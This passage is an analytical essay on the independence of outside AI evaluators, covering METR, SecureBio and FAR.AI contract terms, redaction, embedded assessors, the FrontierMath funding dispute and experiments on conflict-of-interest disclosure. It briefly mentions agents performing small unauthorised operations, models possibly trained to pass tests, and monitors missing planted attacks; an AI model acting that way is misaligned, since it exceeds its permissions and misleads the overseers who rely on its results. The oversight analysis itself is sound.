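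FAR.AI, which charges market rates, limits the same incentive with a cap. Its consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency* allows at most 10% of its yearly revenue to come from for-profit AI developers and charities acting for them. It also promises to publish the fraction of its revenue that comes from this work.

SecureBio chooses its own methods, and OpenAI says it lets outside teams use their own in open-ended testing. But even a well-designed test can miss a danger if the company supplies the wrong version of the model. For example, a model might refuse 98 of 100 dangerous requests with its safety filters on, but help with 60 of them once someone gets around the filters. An evaluator who sees only the filtered version could miss this. SecureBio therefore asks for versions without the filters or the safety training, lists the versions it received, and says in its public report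 if they weren't enough.

SecureBio also keeps some test questions secret from everyone, including the developer. A model that scores 70% on the questions SecureBio has shared and 40% on the secret ones may have seen the shared ones in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train the model to pass particular tasks.

The evaluator also needs control of the write-up. A company usually publishes a long document about a model when it releases it, and an outside test may get one paragraph there. That paragraph can be accurate and still leave out the evaluator's main worry. When SecureBio considers its results suitable for the public, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, and it controls the analysis and wording.

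Redaction is harder to regulate because the same finding can be both confidential and unfavourable. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but it does not let them remove results for being unfavourable. If an evaluator finds that a safety filter stops working on requests longer than 5,000 words, the company can fairly say that this reveals how its filter works, but it is also the most damaging finding in the report. One solution is to publish how often the filter fails and leave out how to make it fail.

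FAR.AI may withhold a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to spare a company competitive harm. It says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. Its non-disclosure agreements often cover unreleased models, but it never signs one that would limit its freedom to comment on models the public can use. The public may therefore not hear FAR.AI's opinion of a model until after the company releases it.

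SecureBio's last term is that if it redacts something, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. A company gives up almost nothing by accepting this. For example, a report might find that a monitoring system caught 95 of 100 planted attacks, but have one paragraph redacted. That paragraph might give the brand of a server, or it might reveal that the monitor was switched off for most of March. A reader who knows that the missing paragraph made the evaluator more worried can discount the 95% figure without learning any secret.

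Bak-Coleman finds AEF-1 much weaker than conflict-of-interest rules in science. Its conflict question covers whether any evaluator works for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, while the journal *PNAS* covers interests from the previous 48 months. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was discussing a job with the company, yet the correct answer to AEF-1's question was "No". METR disclosed the talks, but the standard did not require that person to be taken off the work.

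AEF-1 also bars the company under test, but not its rivals, from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances. American heart specialists' rules for writing treatment guidelines are stricter. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman's most serious criticism is that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. I think that's right, but it would be true of any contract that covers one study at a time. The standard does make interference easier to see, because a company that demanded a change to an unfavourable conclusion would be breaking a published rule. But if an evaluator softened a sentence to get invited back, no one could prove that they had broken a rule.

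### How four companies took part in METR's risk report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows what an evaluator can get from companies that don't have to cooperate. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and told it non-public facts, such as how the companies were using those models. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem.

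METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on the agreements, says the public report was more than 300 pages long. METR needed a company's approval to release that company's non-public evidence, but no company had editorial control over what METR wrote.

A company that can only approve which evidence is published has less power than one that can edit the report, but it can still bias the report. For example, it might let METR publish that the company's monitor reads every action its agents take, but not that the monitor missed 30 of 100 planted attacks. Because METR has editorial control, it can respond by leaving out the reassuring fact or by stating a more pessimistic conclusion than the published evidence supports, though readers would have to take that conclusion on trust.

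A company could also withdraw from the exercise without the public knowing. This worries me more than the rule on evidence, because it affects which companies appear in the report. Suppose six companies begin and three have serious weaknesses. If two of those three read their private reports and leave, the public report covers four companies, only one of which has a serious weakness. The rate falls from a half to a quarter even though everything in the report is true.

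METR has said, with unusual candor, that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise. This is a clear case of anticipation, although the companies weren't paying METR. If METR already knew that strict terms might keep the companies away, the companies didn't have to ask for lenient ones.

METR may well have been right not to require strict terms. If strict terms had attracted one company instead of four, the public would have learned less. Even without them, the finding about small unauthorised operations by agents was unflattering to the companies. METR could easily improve the process by stating how many companies began and how many finished, without naming them. With so few companies at the frontier, readers might guess which had left, but a company that knows this in advance has a reason to stay.

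### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two companies went further and took on embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. The team's six members got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. The published terms compare as follows.

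| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |
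| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR; probably OpenAI for Apollo; unclear for the other two |

Anthropic's lack of a veto got most of the attention. Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are the best the company offers.

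OpenAI's right to redact "confidential" information could be broader than Anthropic's, depending on who decides what counts as confidential. OpenAI can request a delay but not require one, though an assessor that wants to keep its access will find it hard to refuse. When models change quickly, a delay can also have much of the effect of a veto. If a company replaces its best model every three months, a report delayed by three months describes a model that few people still use.

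METR takes no money from AI companies, so they can't punish it by withholding a fee. Apollo generally charges a market rate. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025 and may still own part of it. If so, Goodfire, which is one of OpenAI's assessors, has a shareholder that could gain from bad news about OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake but wouldn't prohibit it, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

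In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations asked for a stricter standard, under which embedded evaluators would have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, a consultancy that is one of Anthropic's other evaluators, would have trouble meeting that condition because in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help clients adopt Anthropic's models.

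The letter also asks for unfiltered access to the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. METR's terms at Anthropic already meet some of these conditions. The funding condition is the hardest to meet through a contract with one company, and is closer to what Koivula and Tlaie wanted from their assessment fund.

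METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer the best evidence so far on how redaction works in practice. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every conclusion that rests on evidence the public can't see. METR also kept its original review online, so anyone can compare the two, and recommended that readers use the original instead of the update.

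METR's next review was a harder test of the terms. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

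The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody without access could have shown how close the figure was. The episode therefore counts in favour of the arrangement. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, yet the awkward comparison still became public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

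Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information covered nearly everything an evaluator learns through its access. Readers' protection was METR's right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Brinsa's complaint that the public got the conclusions without the evidence is fair, though most companies allow evaluators to disclose even less.

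The evaluators who know most about a company are the least free to discuss it informally. In its confidentiality policy, METR instructs staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information. METR also treats some of its relationships with companies as confidential, and warns that saying it lacks access to something can reveal information. These precautions are sensible for anyone trusted with secrets. But a journalist who asks whether METR has seen a company's incident logs may get no answer, so the published report must include all the detail about access that readers need.

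Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors home. Gyges also considers METR too thinly staffed for the job, with nearly 900 Anthropic employees for each METR evaluator. I agree with Gyges about authority, but six people who can look around for themselves may notice a good deal, and if Anthropic asked them to leave, it would now have to explain why in public.

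### Two accounts of what independence requires

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and the people who want to audit those companies disagree about how much independence an assessment needs. The Forum's technical report on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes its member firms' practices. A firm's internal team first measures what a model can do, then checks whether the safeguards are good enough. The Forum says outsiders can help at either stage by confirming the company's claims, making its results more robust with independent methods, or supplying expertise it lacks.

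If a company says that its model can't help a novice grow a virus, a biologist can usefully rerun the company's test, design a different one, or explain why laboratory skill matters more than the test assumes. But the Forum recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", and the company presumably judges when that is. Independence here covers the outsiders' methods, but not necessarily their ability to start an assessment the company doesn't want or tell the public what they found.

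*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that questioned strict income limits for auditors, starts from what the public would need to rely on an auditor's verdict. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an institute that promotes AI audits, wrote it with colleagues at 27 other institutions. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the paper, lists independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring among its eight principles. According to the summary, auditors usually see only what any paying customer sees and rarely get to examine training data or code.

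The paper grades audits on four levels. According to the security consultancy RockCyber, it recommends the first as a baseline for frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. In RockCyber's reading, a strong assessment differs from a weak one in whether the assessor saw non-public information under secure conditions. The paper concludes that even the best current assessments lack the independent access that is normal in established industries.

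Each account suits its source, since the Forum's members would have to submit to audits and Brundage's institute exists to promote them. A company that would rather not be assessed can decide under the Forum's approach that an outside test isn't appropriate this time, while under the auditors' approach the missing audit would itself be a reason for doubt.

### The Meta election studies

Meta worked with outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters in the 2020 US election, and gave them stronger formal rights than most AI evaluators have. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans before seeing results, and had the final say over the papers they led. Meta couldn't block a paper over findings it disliked, and an observer watched the whole process. Meta's staff handled the raw data.

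Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as the project's independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he argued that the academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be, and he didn't think the project should be a model for future work with companies.

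His main worry was outsiders' ignorance rather than censorship. Meta's data and code are so complicated that outsiders "don't know what they don't know", and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them. An academic can ask for a table of every news story that users saw, but can't ask for other tables without knowing they exist.

A later dispute concerned one of the experiments, which compared Facebook's usual feed, arranged by an algorithm, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues reported in *Science* that emergency changes Meta made to its algorithm around the election had temporarily reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. Meta had announced some emergency measures publicly. The usual feed may therefore have looked better in the experiment than it did at other times, and the academics' control of the write-up couldn't have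 prevented this.

By Wagner's test, the contract terms in AEF-1 solve the easier half of the problem, which is protecting what evaluators write about the things they have seen. Employee-like access helps with the harder half, because evaluators who can read internal messages and try internal tools may find problems they would never have thought to ask about. OpenAI's agreed scopes could help less, since someone has to set the scope before the assessor knows what it leaves out.

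A company still decides whether to permit research when it gives researchers employee-like access. Meta decided whether a second project would follow the first, and Anthropic will make the same decision about METR.

### Companies' reasons for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects the public. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards against biological weapons, for example, would help malicious people. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help such people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Customers' conversations also deserve protection, even if an evaluator might learn something from them.

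Security failures at an evaluator can also put its access at risk. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit, as METR (2026) disclosed that August. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near misses. If the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model, the company that supplied the model would have had good reason to hesitate before supplying another.

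METR has since spent more on security. It already allowed only the researchers working on an unreleased model to access it, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. Measures like these cost money, so companies' security demands favour large evaluators over small ones. As a result, a company could have only two or three groups to choose from, and the field could end up with fewer methods.

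In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes the best argument for publishing more. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on the tests. A company's auditor applies rules that other accountants know, whereas an evaluator who signs off an AI system gives an expert opinion that other experts can't improve or reject without seeing the evidence.

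I find this persuasive for most of what evaluators learn. The share of planted attacks that a monitor missed helps an attacker somewhat, but far less than a description of the attacks that worked. Publishing the share and withholding the description until the company has fixed the fault would address most of the security concern. The commercial argument is weaker, because facts such as how much computing power went into a model become less useful to rivals within a year or two. The time limit on redactions proposed in the open letter would work well for such facts.

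Engineers may be able to narrow the conflict further. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* addresses companies' refusal to give access to a model's internal computations, which they fear would expose trade secrets. Outside tests can't reliably detect a hidden ability without that access. The paper proposes running the evaluation inside protected hardware, giving the evaluator a standard set of measurements instead of the model's raw parameters, and controlling what information leaves. An evaluator could then look for a suppressed ability without being able to copy the model. The company would have one less reason to refuse, but it would still have to agree to install the system and keep it running.

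## What disclosure of funding does and does not do

Disclosure means telling readers who paid for research and what other ties could bias it. Unlike refusing or pooling money, disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place. If a company pays a nonprofit $500,000 to test the company's coding agent, the nonprofit still wants to be paid again next year, even if it prints the payment on the report's first page. Readers know about the conflict but have to work out how much to trust the report.

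Disclosure also takes little money or effort, which helps explain its popularity. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure and that some require nothing else. Supporters of disclosure hope that readers will discount biased findings and that researchers will avoid arrangements they would be embarrassed to reveal.

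### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train their models on the answers. Leading models solved less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said the model had solved just over 25%.

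OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI didn't mention this in the first four versions of its paper. In the fifth, which came out on the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who worked on the problems hadn't known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and couldn't even email each other about the problems, so it was natural to assume that no AI company would see the problems either.

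Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied, "We made a mistake". Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing who the funder was, or that it had access to the problems, until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch AI should have refused to sign unless it could tell them. Fortune (2025) reported the apology on 21 January.

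Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them.
- It had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would get only the problem statements.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

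Epoch AI also admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why many didn't know that any AI company was involved.

The 50 problems were for a holdout set, the part of a test that developers can't study in advance. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until the team had tested the model on the holdout set, The Decoder reported. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see even these problem statements. A company with the statements could hire mathematicians to solve them, so withholding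 the solutions gives only partial protection.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used them to guide the development of o3. When Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3, its results suggested that OpenAI's 25% was an upper bound, according to BusinessGhana. But that version ran with less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, or a different selection of problems (180 against Epoch AI's 290). The late disclosure did harm because, for about a month, readers didn't know that OpenAI owned the test and assumed the company had never seen it.

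### What Epoch AI discloses now

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to "a subset" of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats that sentence beside its own chart, so it also reaches people who never visit Epoch AI's website. But "a subset" is vague. Under the terms Epoch AI described in January 2025, OpenAI had the solutions to 250 of the 300 problems, or 83%.

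The funding page also lists paid work for companies, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. OpenAI appears three times, once for the development of FrontierMath and twice for work in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch AI gives amounts for most donations but for none of this paid work, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI provided 1% of its income or 20%. One LessWrong commenter used job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

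Epoch AI's note on its test of xAI's model Grok 4 is a better example of disclosure. It states that xAI paid for the test and provided computing credits, that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, and that it publishes all results however the model performs. Epoch AI published Grok 4's score of 2% on the hardest problems, along with a warning that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

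Knowing who funded a benchmark doesn't tell a reader whether its answer key is right. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Even a perfect funding statement wouldn't have revealed these errors, which were the benchmark's most serious technical fault.

### A statement attached to one study

Partnership on AI attached a statement to one of its studies, naming Apple as a contributor and mentioning an Apple employee on the board. This statement is more useful than a general list of funders because it covers the study the reader is looking at. A list of donors would also have missed the board seat, which may matter more than the money.

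The statement gives no amounts, though, and doesn't explain why it singles out Apple from the other companies that contribute. It also doesn't say whether the Apple employee commented on the study. Much of it explains why corporate contributions shouldn't influence the research. That may be true, but a reader who wants to judge the risk would learn more from the size of Apple's contribution.

### Experiments on admitting a conflict

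The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which 147 students played a game about the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and estimated the jar's value. All listeners earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the listener guessed too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, a prominent note disclosed it.

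The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation with the same title, gives the full results:

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Listener's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
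| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between those suggestions and listeners' estimates grew by only $2.47, and even that increase could have been chance. Listeners did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

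With disclosure, the average estimate in the coin experiment was only two cents from the true average, because people tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice offset this. Individual estimates were still less accurate, because they were more scattered. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a follow-up using house prices, which people could judge better. Listeners again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

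Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate. When Sah combined the two studies, however, listeners were worse off financially with disclosure. Disclosure's effect on advisers is better established than its effect on the people they advise.

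Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In another experiment, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people advised to choose it, 52% did so when the adviser kept the conflict of interest secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it, according to Loewenstein and colleagues. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was much weaker when they learned of the conflict privately from someone else. Someone reading an AI evaluation alone should feel little of this pressure, though an official who regularly meets the evaluator might feel more.

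Disclosure has had better results in other experiments. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let investors punish their advisers, and disclosure then reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that this experiment made it unrealistically easy to punish liars. Real advisers can usually claim, often truthfully, that they believed what they said.

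AI evaluators fall between these cases. Repeating a test can expose invented results, but an evaluator that picked an easy test can always say the test seemed reasonable. Disclosure probably works better against invented results, which are likely the rarer problem.

Disclosure may also reduce trust in honest researchers. In six experiments with 1,766 people, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that participants thought worse of advisers who disclosed a conflict, even when the advice was good and participants had enough information to tell. A nonprofit that discloses a company's payment could therefore lose more trust than a rival that hides one.

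### Ties that researchers leave out

Disclosure usually relies on people to report their own ties, and many don't. In the study of 295 prominent social media papers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent industry ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. If those 20% all fall within the 49%, readers could not have found the ties in about three in five of the papers that had them. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

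Some of the people who judged the papers had ties too. Editors with recent industry ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of all the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. That figure is less certain, because they had to guess anonymous reviewers' ties from those of the few reviewers who let journals name them.

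The researchers' definition of a tie is broad. It includes having worked with a company's employees on earlier research, and a tie to Google counts even if the paper is about Twitter. Some authors may have honestly thought such ties irrelevant. Outsiders also can't check the individual cases, since the researchers withheld their data to protect the people in it. But the count probably misses a lot of funding. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

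Their own declaration is unusually detailed. It covers conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for, a paid talk at Amazon, and one researcher's unpaid role on a $50,000 Meta grant. They also suggest that independent researchers specify the ties they don't have, such as funding from or employment at any social media company, because the usual "no competing interests" statement has become hard to believe.

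### Whether disclosure deters bad arrangements

The better argument for disclosure is that it changes behaviour before any reader sees the research. A nonprofit that knows it must publish a contract's terms may refuse terms that would look bad.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested disclosure with a dot-counting game. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired as usual, and their advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it. When advisers could choose between a payment for accuracy and one for overestimates, 63% chose the conflicted payment without disclosure, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure also raised the share of listeners who got within ten dots of the right answer from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, it cut the share of advisers who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%.

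A nonprofit can usually decline a contract, so these experiments fit its position better than the coin-jar experiments do. But the advisers knew that disclosure would happen, except in the third experiment, where some could choose whether to disclose. Of those, 23% accepted the conflict, though listeners always learned when an adviser had not disclosed. Readers of research seldom notice a missing disclosure, as the social media papers show.

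FrontierMath fits the argument fairly well. OpenAI controlled when Epoch AI could name OpenAI publicly, so neither had to defend the terms in public when they agreed on them. After the contractor's complaint, Epoch AI changed its funding statements and, in July 2026, launched a successor made up of problems that mathematicians haven't solved, with programs called verifiers that check proposed solutions. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns this new benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to anyone. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI also commits not to give any buyer exclusive access.

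OpenAI was still the only buyer when the new benchmark launched, and it had commissioned harder problems for the original benchmark after the first 300. Exposure therefore seems to have discouraged secrecy and exclusive ownership, but not the payments. That may be the right outcome, since some critics on LessWrong objected to the concealment, not the money. Epoch AI may also have had more bargaining power by then, because Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, had supported a pilot of the new benchmark, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each factor mattered.

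Disclosure could have affected the mathematicians most. If they had known in 2024 that OpenAI would own their problems, some might have refused to write any, and Epoch AI could have used those refusals to demand better terms. By January 2025, the mathematicians had already handed over their work.

### What to put in a funding statement

A useful funding disclosure names the funder and states the amount, the funder's share of the organisation's income, the funder's rights under the contract, and any contributions in kind.

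| | FrontierMath paper, December 2024 | Epoch AI's clarification, January 2025 | Epoch AI's note on Grok 4 | Partnership on AI's study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | No | No | No | No |
| Share of income | No | No | No | No |
| Contract rights | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Contributions in kind | No | Technical expertise | Computing credits | No |

None of them gives an amount or a share of income, although readers need both. A $500,000 payment is half the income of a nonprofit that takes in $1 million a year, but only 2% of the income of one that takes in $25 million. If the amount is commercially sensitive, the nonprofit can give a range, such as 5% to 10% of its income.

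Contract rights matter most when the payer can see or change the work. The disclosure statement should say who chose the question, who owns the data, who saw a draft, and whether the payer could delay publication or remove anything. If the payer did remove something, the statement should say whether that affects the conclusions, as SecureBio already does. It should also list relevant jobs, board seats and shareholdings, which METR's policy of disclosing remaining conflicts in its reports should cover.

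For an invented evaluator, the whole statement could be this short:

> Company A paid us $600,000 for this study, about 12% of our income this year, and gave us model credits worth $150,000. It proposed the subject, and we chose the tests. It owns the 300 test questions and has the answers to 250 of them. It read a draft two weeks before publication and removed one passage as confidential. The removal does not affect our conclusions. It could not block or delay publication. One of our nine directors works for Company A.

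The disclosure statement should appear in the study itself, because many people who read a study or copy its charts will never look at a separate funding page. Outside contributors should see the parts about the payer, ownership and access before they agree to take part.
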